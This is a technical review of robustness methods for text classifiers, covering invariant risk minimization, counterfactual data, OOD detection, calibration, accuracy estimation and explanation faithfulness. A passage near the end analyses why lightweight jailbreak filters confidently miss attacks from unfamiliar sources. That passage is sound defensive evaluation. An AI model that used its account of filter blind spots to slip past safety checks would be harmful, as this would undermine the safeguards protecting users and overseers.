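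The original demonstration of IRM used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. IRM did worse than ERM in the training environments but better when the relationship between colour and label was reversed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the problem to two binary features, as in the example above, and found environments where IRMv1 learns a worse classifier than ERM does. IRMv1's penalty only measures whether rescaling all the scores would reduce the loss, a weaker condition than IRM was meant to impose.

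IRM can't detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every training environment. This may explain why IRM never beat ERM on another set of coloured digits in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020). Each label had two colours, and in one test their proportions were 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. If the two labels shared no colours, as the description suggests, colour identified the label perfectly in both environments.

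Memorization makes the penalty ineffective, as it does group DRO. If a large network fits every training example with high confidence, $\sigma(z) - y$ is close to zero for each example, which makes the derivative close to zero in every environment.

A change in prevalence can make IRM counterproductive. If flu is much more common in one hospital than in another, the same note should get a different probability of flu in each. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that requiring a single classifier to be best for both therefore conflicts with Bayes' rule. They kept the labels balanced in their experiments to avoid this problem.

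### Adding edited texts

Counterfactual data can directly break a known correlation. A developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier reacts to the word "Muslim" can copy each comment containing it, replace the word with one for another religious group, and keep the label. Training then minimizes the ordinary average loss over the originals and copies. In the token example, adding a copy of every text with the token switched and the label unchanged makes the token agree with the label exactly 50% of the time, whatever the rate was before.

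Editing a training text helps only if the edit changes every trace of the feature and the new label is right. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of pairing "he is a doctor" with "she is a doctor", but in a longer biography, a first name or the words "his wife" would still reveal the original gender. The edit can also change the correct label, as some adversarial replacements do. And a classifier may learn the style of the synthetic texts instead of the task, as BERT partly did when McCoy and colleagues added template sentences to its training data.

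Random edits don't require knowing the shortcut, but they offer less protection and can lower accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried EDA, which makes small random changes such as replacing, swapping or deleting words, on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI itself fell from 89.4% to 65.6%. Deleting "not" from a hypothesis can turn a contradiction into an entailment, so many of the altered examples probably had wrong labels.

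### Why do the comparisons disagree?

Two broad comparisons found little benefit from special training methods, while one recent study found large and consistent gains from IRM.

*WILDS* compared ERM with group DRO, IRM and CORAL on ten datasets. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features. Two of the datasets test text classifiers. On Amazon reviews, the training and test sets contain different reviewers, and the measure is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

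| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Amazon reviews, 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |

The three methods gave a clear benefit only on toxic comments, but *WILDS* attributes the gains of CORAL and IRM there to their implementation, which sampled the rarer groups more often. On the other eight datasets, which contain images, molecules and program code, ERM performed best or nearly best.

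Yuan and colleagues compared ERM with five other methods on their BOSS benchmark. Besides EDA, they tried FreeLB (adversarial changes to word vectors during training), focal loss (more weight on examples the model finds hard), label smoothing (less extreme target probabilities) and an ensemble method designed to counter dataset bias. These are averages of their published accuracies on the three classification tasks:

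| Method | Three training sources | Nine other sources |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.2% | 55.5% |
| EDA | 81.5% | 54.2% |
| FreeLB | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| Focal loss | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 88.8% | 55.2% |
| Ensemble | 70.5% | 44.9% |

The best method gained less than one point on the other sources. The comparison may be unfair to all five methods, because Yuan and colleagues write that they applied them to T5-base, but the ERM scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for the larger T5-large. BOSS did not test group DRO, *Just Train Twice*, deep feature reweighting or IRM. The five methods it did test don't use groups or environments, so they get no direct evidence about which correlations are unstable.

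Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM with shortcuts of three origins (label-generated, confounding and selection) on three datasets. In each of the nine settings, they made the shortcut stronger in one training environment than in the other, then reversed it in the test set. These are accuracies on the reversed test sets, first for ERM and then for IRM:

| Origin of the shortcut | Amazon: helpful or not | News topics | Film plots: genre |
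|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) improved scores in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. However, it lowered scores by 2.2 to 11.7 points on text where the shortcut still predicted the label.

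The study's design explains much of the difference from *WILDS*. Grunenwald and colleagues created the shortcuts by inserting words or selecting texts, and built the environments to differ in exactly the correlation that would later reverse. The Amazon data in *WILDS* has more than 5,000 training reviewers, but it was not designed so that a shortcut would vary among them or reverse among the new reviewers. When Grunenwald and colleagues made their two environments more alike, IRM's advantage tended to shrink. With identical environments, IRM has no differences it can use to identify the shortcut.

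Evidence from NLI supports this explanation. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov in which IRM had limited benefits when the environments were the natural genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations. IRM did better when Dranker and colleagues constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

The test sets also favoured IRM, because a full reversal is the worst case for a classifier that uses the shortcut. In the worked example, if the token agrees with the label in a share $p$ of new texts, the ERM classifier's accuracy is $0.4 + 0.5p$. This exceeds the signal's 80% accuracy when $p > 0.8$, so IRM helps only if the shortcut becomes less reliable than it was on average in training.

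Grunenwald and colleagues trained a linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT encoder. That layer can't memorize tens of thousands of texts, which protects IRM from the failure that can occur when large networks memorize their training data. *WILDS* also used DistilBERT for text but fine-tuned the whole network, and Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to that setting.

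They also published results from their search for a good $\lambda$, and some are less favourable to IRM than the nine wins. They state that every version of IRM beat ERM in the search, but the published accuracies for confounding show ERM 2 to 5 points ahead of IRM at the chosen $\lambda = 100$, on all three datasets and at all four levels of label noise. ERM scored at least 78% on news topics in those runs, compared with 24.4% in the main experiment, so the shortcut must have hurt its accuracy much less. IRM's advantage under confounding therefore depends on how harmful the shortcut is, while its advantage for the other two origins is more consistent.

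### When the suppressed feature means something

Ignoring a word such as "moon", which gives no useful information about a book review, does not reduce a classifier's accuracy outside the training data. But many real shortcuts carry some useful information. In the worked example, an operator whose new texts resemble the second environment would classify 90% of them correctly by following the token and 80% by following the signal.

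Grunenwald and colleagues examined such a case with the film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly with praise and Adam Sandler's mostly with criticism. The encoder may already have learned associations with these names in pretraining. The accuracy below is pooled across reviews with no added name, a helpful name and a misleading name. The last two columns show how many points lower accuracy was with a misleading name than with no added name.

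| Training | Pooled accuracy | Fall on negative reviews | Fall on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A small penalty reduced the effect of misleading names without lowering accuracy. At $\lambda = 100$, accuracy on reviews *without* an added name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%, so the penalty had also suppressed information that the classifier needed for ordinary reviews. The average fall of 4.9 points when names were added understates their effect at that setting, because it combines a large fall on negative reviews with a gain on positive ones. Adam Sandler's name now made the classifier more likely to recognize a positive review, although in training it had indicated a negative one.

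The penalty helped more when the shortcut was harmful and the rest of the text was informative enough to replace it. On biographies of people in the minority gender of their profession, IRM raised average accuracy from 28.3% to 72.3% for pairs of similar professions and from 58.4% to 85.3% for dissimilar pairs. Accuracy rose for all ten pairs, though it reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, which is worse than guessing.

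### Choosing settings without target data

Every method here has at least one setting that can determine whether it helps, such as the weight $\lambda$ or when to stop training. Developers usually choose these settings by accuracy or loss on held-out data. If those data come from the training distribution, this tends to favour ERM, because suppressing a shortcut worsens results wherever the shortcut still works.

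Published results often avoid this difficulty by using information that a developer may not have. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on test sets with the reversed shortcut. They used 1000 for the biographies, and 10 was the most accurate setting for the film reviews. *Invariant Risk Minimization* used a value of about 91,257 for its coloured digits, which came from a random search over 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021). A range this wide gives a developer little idea of where to start on a new problem.

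Holding out a whole environment for validation is more realistic than validating on the target. *WILDS* chose settings on validation data from sources found in neither the training nor the test set, and this worked as well as or better than validating on data from the training sources. It notes that earlier researchers found the reverse on a collection of image datasets with fewer and more dissimilar environments. With IRM, this approach requires at least three environments, one to hold out and two for training.

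The shortcut must also be weak enough in the held-out environment for validation to favour removing it. In the worked example, suppose the token agrees with the label in 80% of the texts in a third environment. The ERM classifier has a loss of 0.37 there and the signal-only classifier has a loss of 0.50, so validation favours keeping the shortcut. The signal-only classifier has the lower loss only if the token agrees with the label in less than about 66% of the texts. A developer whose sources all share a strong shortcut can't learn from them that the classifier should ignore it, and needs either some labelled text from elsewhere or a good reason to believe that the correlation is spurious.

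## Can a classifier's errors be detected without new labels?

The operator of a deployed classifier usually has plenty of new texts but no correct labels for them. There are still three things the operator can try to find out:

- whether a particular text is unlike the training data (*OOD detection*)
- whether a particular prediction is likely to be wrong, so that the system can withhold it (*selective prediction*)
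- how accurate the classifier is on a whole new batch (*accuracy estimation*)

People often confuse these tasks, partly because many methods for all of them start from the classifier's confidence. But an unfamiliar text can be easy to classify. The T5 model that Yuan and colleagues trained on product reviews classified 92.7% of film reviews correctly. A classifier can also mislabel a familiar-looking text, for example when a shortcut word appears in a text whose correct label is the opposite of the word's usual one.

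### Scoring how unfamiliar a text is

OOD detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability the classifier gives to its chosen label. A low value suggests the text may be unfamiliar.

The softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The *energy* method also uses their overall level. Its score is $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the negative of the energy. Logits of 10 and 6 give the same maximum probability as logits of 4 and 0 (98.2%), but the first pair scores 10.02 and the second 4.02. Training tends to produce large logits for texts like the training examples, so a low score can be a sign of an unfamiliar text even when one label has a high probability.

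The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the vector $h$ that represents the text. The developer computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training vectors, then measures how far a new vector lies from the mean:

$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

The inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the training vectors vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, independently, a vector 10 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 along the first direction and 100 along the second. Its ordinary (Euclidean) distance would be the same in both directions. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, compared the two distances on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. The AUC was 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with Euclidean. Another option is to measure the distance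 to the nearest training texts, which works even if the training vectors form several separate clusters.

### New topics and new styles

A text can be unfamiliar because its topic calls for a label that the classifier doesn't have (*semantic shift*), or because its source or style is new while the labels stay the same (*background shift*). Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, tested eight detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. These are some of the AUCs, in percent, where 50 is guessing:

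| Training texts | Unfamiliar texts | Maximum probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Headlines from other news categories | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| News headlines | Tweets on similar topics | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| News headlines | Film reviews (IMDb) | 96.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| News headlines | Texts in other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Posts about computers | Posts about politics | 91.5 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
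| Film reviews (IMDb) | Yelp reviews | 76.0 | 74.9 | 97.5 |

In the four tests shown for the classifier trained on news headlines, all three detectors did well on texts far from the training data, such as other languages, and did worst on other categories of headline from the same news site. Energy was better than maximum probability for new topics, but not for reviews from another site. A sentiment classifier's logits mainly reflect whether a text is positive or negative, so praise for a restaurant looks much like praise for a film. The vectors contain more information about the subject, which probably explains the large advantage of nearest neighbours on Yelp.

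Whether that advantage is useful depends on what the operator wants to know. If the classifier labels most Yelp reviews correctly, its high confidence is justified, yet that confidence lowers the maximum-probability method's AUC. High confidence is never justified on a text whose class the classifier has no label for, because every prediction on it is wrong.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) also found that the best method depends on the kind of shift. It compared methods based on the classifier's confidence with methods that use a language model to estimate how probable the text is, across 14 pairs of English datasets. The language models were consistently better at detecting background shift, such as a change in style, and worse at detecting semantic shift, such as a new topic. This is probably because style affects most of the words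 in a text, while a new topic may change only a few. Both kinds of method generally failed on challenge data, which consists of familiar-looking examples designed to make classifiers fail.

Detection methods can also fail to flag scrambled text. Baran and colleagues made fake headlines from words drawn at random from a training category. A person would immediately recognise these as nonsense, but maximum probability detected them with an AUC of only 59.0, and nearest neighbours with an AUC of 67.6.

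### An average can hide the anomaly

Detectors often average a text's token vectors before measuring a distance, which can remove the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two with vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have averages close to (0, 0), so no detector based on the average can separate them.

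AP-OOD replaces the plain average of a text's token vectors with several weighted averages. It learns a set of directions and, for each one, gives more weight to the tokens whose vectors point that way. It compares each weighted average with the same kind of average over the training texts and adds up the squared differences. With equal weights and as many directions as the vectors have dimensions, this reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

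Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar texts, then measured the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar texts also accepted. For a model trained to summarize BBC news, AP-OOD lowered the average rate over four other sources from 27.84%, for the best earlier method, to 4.67%. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the rate fell from 74.20% to 12.88%. For a model that translates English into French, the average over eight sources fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%. AP-OOD accepted 26% of the texts about information technology but 94% of the test sentences in newstest2014. Those sentences belong to the same translation project as the training data, so they may not have been very unfamiliar.

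Both models generate text, so these results don't show how well AP-OOD would work with a text classifier. The only classifier in the main experiments identified machines from sound recordings. With that classifier, AP-OOD had a false-positive rate of 22.35%, compared with 36.43% for maximum probability.

### Is an unfamiliar text a harmful one?

Ganguly and colleagues use OOD detection as a safety filter for language models. Their system learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags anything that looks unlike them. At a threshold that caught 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

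The harmless texts, however, came from collections of instructions for chatbots, so a detector could score well just by telling instructions from tweets, whether or not the tweets were offensive. Adding harmless tweets to the test would show how much of the result depends on this difference. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, which is better evidence because that benchmark contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Even so, how strange a request sounds doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful.

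### When is a prediction likely to be wrong?

To decide which predictions to trust, an operator needs a score that is lower for errors than for correct answers. It also helps if the classifier is calibrated, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. This invented example sorts 1,000 comments from the training source and 1,000 from a new source by the classifier's confidence:

| Confidence | Average confidence | Training source: comments | Wrong | New source: comments | Wrong |
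|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 0.98 | 600 | 12 | 450 | 90 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.90 | 180 | 18 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.75 | 120 | 30 | 150 | 60 |
| Below 0.70 | 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 200 | 90 |
| All | | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and take the average gap weighted by the size of each bin:

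$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

On the training source, accuracy equals average confidence in every bin, so the ECE is zero. On the new source, it is

$$0.45 \times 0.18 + 0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.15 \times 0.15 + 0.20 \times 0.05 \approx 0.15.$$

The classifier is right 70% of the time there, but its average confidence is 85%.

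Developers often improve calibration by *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out labelled text. But Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that networks calibrated on one source are seldom calibrated on another. Computing the expected calibration error (ECE) on the new source requires labels, so an operator without them can't see the miscalibration.

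Good calibration isn't enough to identify errors. A classifier that gave every comment a confidence of 0.90 and was right on 90% of them would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its wrong predictions would have the same confidence as its right ones.

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of texts it answers, and *risk* is the error rate on those texts. For the comments above:

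| Threshold | Training source: coverage | Risk | New source: coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 2.0% | 45% | 20.0% |
| 0.85 | 78% | 3.8% | 65% | 23.1% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 6.7% | 80% | 26.3% |
| None | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 30.0% |

An operator willing to accept a 4% error rate would choose a threshold of 0.85. On the new source, 23% of the answers at that threshold are wrong. Without new labels, the operator can see coverage fall from 78% to 65%, which is a useful warning, but can't see that the error rate has grown sixfold.

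*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that selective prediction can also increase the differences in accuracy between groups. Suppose a shortcut makes a classifier confidently label sentences with "nobody" as contradictions. Among the entailments that contain "nobody", the errors then have high confidence and the correct answers have low confidence, so raising the confidence threshold removes the correct answers first.

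### Estimating accuracy on a new batch

Average confidence gives a simple estimate of accuracy, but in the example it is 85% when the true accuracy is 70%. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on held-out labelled text from the training source. In the example, it is 10%.
2. Find the threshold $t$ for which the same share of those texts has confidence below $t$. Here $t$ is 0.70, because 100 of the 1,000 comments are below it.
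3. Count the share of new texts with confidence below $t$. This is the estimated error rate, and here it is 20%.

If $s(x)$ is the confidence on text $x$, ATC chooses $t$ so that $P_{\text{source}}(s(x) < t)$ equals the source error rate, then estimates the new error rate as $P_{\text{new}}(s(x) < t)$. It assumes only that the number of texts below $t$ still equals the number of errors on the new source, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example, 60 of the 100 training-source comments below $t$ are classified correctly. On the new source, the number of comments below $t$ no longer equals the number of errors, so the estimated accuracy of 80% is closer than 85% but still 10 points too high.

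Garg and colleagues tested ATC on text with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 points on the toxic comments in CivilComments-WILDS. Average confidence after temperature scaling was off by 2.4 and 11.0 points. ATC looks less useful on the toxic comments because, if the true accuracy is 70%, labelling about 27 randomly chosen comments also gives an average error of 7.1 points. Matching ATC on the Amazon reviews would take more than 500 labels.

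ATC can fail badly when the new data contains unfamiliar kinds of examples. In image experiments where each label covered new subtypes (such as a new breed under "dog"), its average error in estimating accuracy reached 18 points on one dataset.

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled text without assuming something about the shift. Suppose half the comments in the training data contain a certain word, and 90% of those are toxic, compared with 30% of the rest. A classifier that flags all the comments with the word, and no others, is right 80% of the time. In a new batch, only 25% of comments contain the word. The classifier's accuracy on this batch depends on whether the toxicity rates for comments with and without the word have also changed, which cannot be determined from the unlabelled text alone.

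- Under covariate shift, comments with and without the word are as likely to be toxic as before. Accuracy is $0.25 \times 90\% + 0.75 \times 70\% = 75\%$.
- Under label shift, 75% of toxic comments and 12.5% of harmless ones contain the word, as before. The batch must then be 20% toxic, and accuracy is $0.2 \times 75\% + 0.8 \times 87.5\% = 85\%$.

The same unlabelled texts can have different correct labels under different shifts, so the texts alone don't determine a classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues proved that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined without new labels only if the assumptions about the shift fully determine the probability of each label given each new text.

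### Using agreement between classifiers

If classifiers' accuracies on the new source fall on a line when plotted against their accuracies on the training source, an operator who knew the line could use it to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates this line without new labels by using *agreement*, the share of texts to which two classifiers give the same label, whether right or wrong. The paper found that when accuracy lies on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks usually lies on nearly the same line.

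To use this, the operator collects several networks trained on the same source and computes the agreement of each pair on source text and on new text. After stretching both scales with the inverse normal distribution function $\Phi^{-1}$, the operator fits a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{source}}) + b$$

If the points lie close to the line, the operator applies the same $a$ and $b$ to each network's accuracy on the source. For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of source texts and 69.1% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 90.3%. Then $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$, and a network with 93.3% accuracy on the source has an estimated accuracy of 81.6% on the new text. A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others, which requires at least three networks.

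With the refined version, estimates were usually within about 2 points of the true accuracy on datasets where the linear relationship held. On two datasets where it didn't, the average error was about 5 points, compared with 12 for ATC. Versions saved during a single training run also gave fairly good estimates, so the operator doesn't have to train many separate networks.

When the fit is poor, the operator knows not to trust the estimate, which is an advantage over ATC. But a good fit shows only that *agreement* lies on a line. The operator has to assume that accuracy lies on the same line, because checking would require labels. If all the networks learned the same shortcut and it reverses, they can keep agreeing while all being wrong. Baek and colleagues leave for future study the shifts where better models do worse on the new source, and Yuan and colleagues found such a case in toxicity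 detection. The evidence also comes almost entirely from images. The only language test was on question answering, and the agreement and accuracy lines didn't match for models other than neural networks, such as random forests.

### Confident errors

A classifier's confidence is least useful for detecting errors when the classifier is sure of a wrong answer. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied filters that detect *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. They trained some filters on four collections of prompts and tested them on five others, where the attacks had different phrasing and structure. The filters that needed the least computation used weighted counts of words and character sequences. One of these caught 96% of attacks when the training and test prompts came from the same mixture of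 sources, but only 26% when the test prompts came from new sources.

The filter labeled most of the attacks it missed "benign" with high confidence. It did this for 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (72.2%), so the system let them through without passing them to a larger model. The threshold for "high confidence" was loose, covering any score below 0.35 on a scale where 1 means malicious. These errors occur because words that never appeared in training don't affect the score, which therefore depends only on the familiar words in an attack. Calibration on the training sources didn't prevent the problem, since the calibrated filters in the study also missed at least 73% of the attacks.

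The test set contained only 100 benign prompts and was 97% malicious. Labelling every prompt malicious would give an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of attacks caught) of 0.985. The best filter, a neural network with about 130 million parameters, scored 0.981. Based on its precision and detection rate, it flagged about 41 of the 100 benign prompts. It did distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones, but with far more false alarms than a reader would expect from its F1 score. Majhi and colleagues also describe a single version of this network for all their tests, including a test that mixed all nine sources, so it may have seen prompts from the "unfamiliar" sources in training.

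An OOD detector might have caught many of the attacks that the word-based filters missed. Even a count of unknown words could reveal that a prompt is unfamiliar, although it would also flag harmless prompts from new sources. The count would not help when a shortcut reverses, because the words are all familiar. Confidence gives little warning either. In the earlier example, average confidence falls only from 90% to 77%, while accuracy falls to 10%.

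## What can explanations reveal about a classifier, and where do they fail?

An explanation could show the developer which words the classifier relies on, and so reveal a shortcut before the correlation behind it reverses. The most common kind is *feature attribution*, which scores each token by its contribution to a prediction. Software usually displays the scores as highlights over the text.

Different explanation methods can highlight different words for the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four explanations of one BERT prediction about a film review. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and another gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names wouldn't know which method to believe.

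### Hiding words

The simplest method deletes a word and measures how much the prediction changes. Here is an invented example for the review "a great, moving film":

| Words kept (besides "a" and "film") | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "great" and "moving" | 98% |
| "great" | 95% |
| "moving" | 96% |
| neither | 50% |

Deleting one word at a time understates the importance of words that repeat the same evidence, which are common in reviews. Deleting "great" lowers the score by 2 points and deleting "moving" lowers it by 3, but when both are deleted the classifier can only guess.

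*Shapley values* deal with this by adding the words one at a time and averaging each word's contribution over every possible order. "Great" adds 45 points if it comes first (95 − 50) and 2 if it comes second (98 − 96), so its score is 23.5. "Moving" scores 24.5, and together they account for the whole 48-point difference. In general, if $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ remain, word $i$ of $n$ scores

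$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

A 30-word text has about a billion such subsets, so a method called KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a couple of thousand.

LIME also hides random sets of words, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain. The linear model's weights are the scores. LIME gives more influence to versions closer to the original text, which affects the scores. If all four versions above have equal influence, the scores are again 23.5 and 24.5. If the version with neither word has no influence, they are 2 and 3.

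### Gradients

A developer with access to the classifier's parameters can compute the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to each token's vector $x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as the vector changes. Some methods turn this gradient into a single score by taking its length, and others by taking its dot product with the token's vector (*gradient times input*).

Gradients can understate an input's effect when the classifier is confident. Suppose the probability of "positive" is $\sigma(4x)$ for a single input number $x$. At $x=1$ the probability is 98% and the curve is nearly flat, so gradient times input is only 7 percentage points. But at $x=0$ the probability is 50%, so changing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises it by 48 points.

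*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over $m$ steps between an uninformative baseline $b$ and the actual input:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and for the baseline, which is 48 points in this example. The developer can use zero vectors or the vector of a mask token as the baseline, and the scores depend on this choice.

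### Does attention explain a prediction?

BERT and nearly all current language models contain *attention heads*, which update each token's vector using a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens of the text. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model already computes them, so they seem to explain its output without extra computation.

The main objection to using attention weights as explanations is that a weight shows how much a head takes from a token but not what information it takes. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "awful" a weight of 0.1. If the vector from "the" would raise the score for "negative" by 0.1 at full weight and the vector from "awful" would raise it by 5, then "the" contributes 0.09 and "awful" contributes 0.5. In later layers, the vector at "the" may also contain information that earlier layers copied from "awful". Bastings and colleagues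 cite earlier evidence against attention as an explanation and leave attention out of their comparison.

Attention is, however, part of the model's computation, so researchers can intervene on it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only with praise and another's only with criticism. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, but the name that appeared with criticism lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%.

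To find out how, they ran the model on a review with the bad actor's name and on the same review with a random name. They then repeated the first run, replacing the output of one component at a time with its output from the second run. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest effect, and the most influential head paid more attention to the bad actor's name than to random names.

As a check, they did the reverse, inserting the bad actor's activations into runs with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with the random name, 63.5% with the bad actor's name, and 72.1% with the random name and the inserted activations. The components they found therefore reproduce a little over half of the shortcut's effect. Attention did point to the right word here, but the interventions were needed to establish that the head mattered and how much.

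### Testing an explanation by deletion

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what the model actually computed. It can look convincing to a person without being faithful. The usual tests remove the highest-scoring tokens and see how the prediction responds:

- One test counts the share of tokens it must remove before the label changes. A smaller share means a better explanation.
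- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the label's probability after removing a fixed number of top tokens.
- *Sufficiency* measures how well the prediction holds up when only the top tokens remain.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, show how such a test can go wrong, using the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words". Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. These are the probabilities of "positive" as they removed words in order of importance, either putting an "unknown" token in each word's place or deleting it outright:

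| Removed so far | Replaced | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| and "images" | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| and "solemn" | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| and "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| and "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The label never changes, so the first test gives this explanation the worst possible score, though its ranking is sensible. The classifier also assigns a 94.6% probability to the positive label when given only the word "words". That input is unlike anything it was trained on, so the prediction is weak evidence of how the classifier processes the full phrase.

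The general objection to deletion tests is that their scores mix the quality of the explanation with the classifier's behaviour on damaged text. Crothers and colleagues compared the classifiers' internal vectors for intact and masked texts, and found that masking just two words of a short film-review sentence moved its vector far outside the usual range. Each mask moves a longer text's vector less, but it takes more masks to change the label. LIME and Shapley values have the same weakness because they also compute their scores from damaged texts.

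### Same predictions, different explanations

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared the explanations of different classifiers for the same texts. They covered all 16 combinations of four datasets (financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession) and four pretrained encoders from the BERT and RoBERTa families.

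The first test compared two trained versions of each classifier that differed only in the random starting values of the layers above the encoder. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of test texts. The second test compared a trained classifier with one whose upper layers still had random values.

For each text, they took the top quarter of tokens from each explanation and computed the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. For one positive review, two trained versions of BERT each had six top tokens and shared only "at" and "yarn", a similarity of 2/10, or 20%. Choosing both sets at random would give about 14% on average. These are the averages over the 16 cases:

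| Method | Two trained versions | Trained and untrained | Cases where the two figures differ by at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |

A similarity of 68% means that the two sets share about four fifths of their tokens, so explanations from two training runs mostly agree. More troublingly, the second column shows that gradient explanations of a trained classifier resembled those of an untrained one just as closely. For a headline about Nokia's falling share price, both explanations had the same eight top tokens, including a comma, a full stop and "Friday". Only KernelSHAP explanations differed clearly between trained and untrained classifiers.

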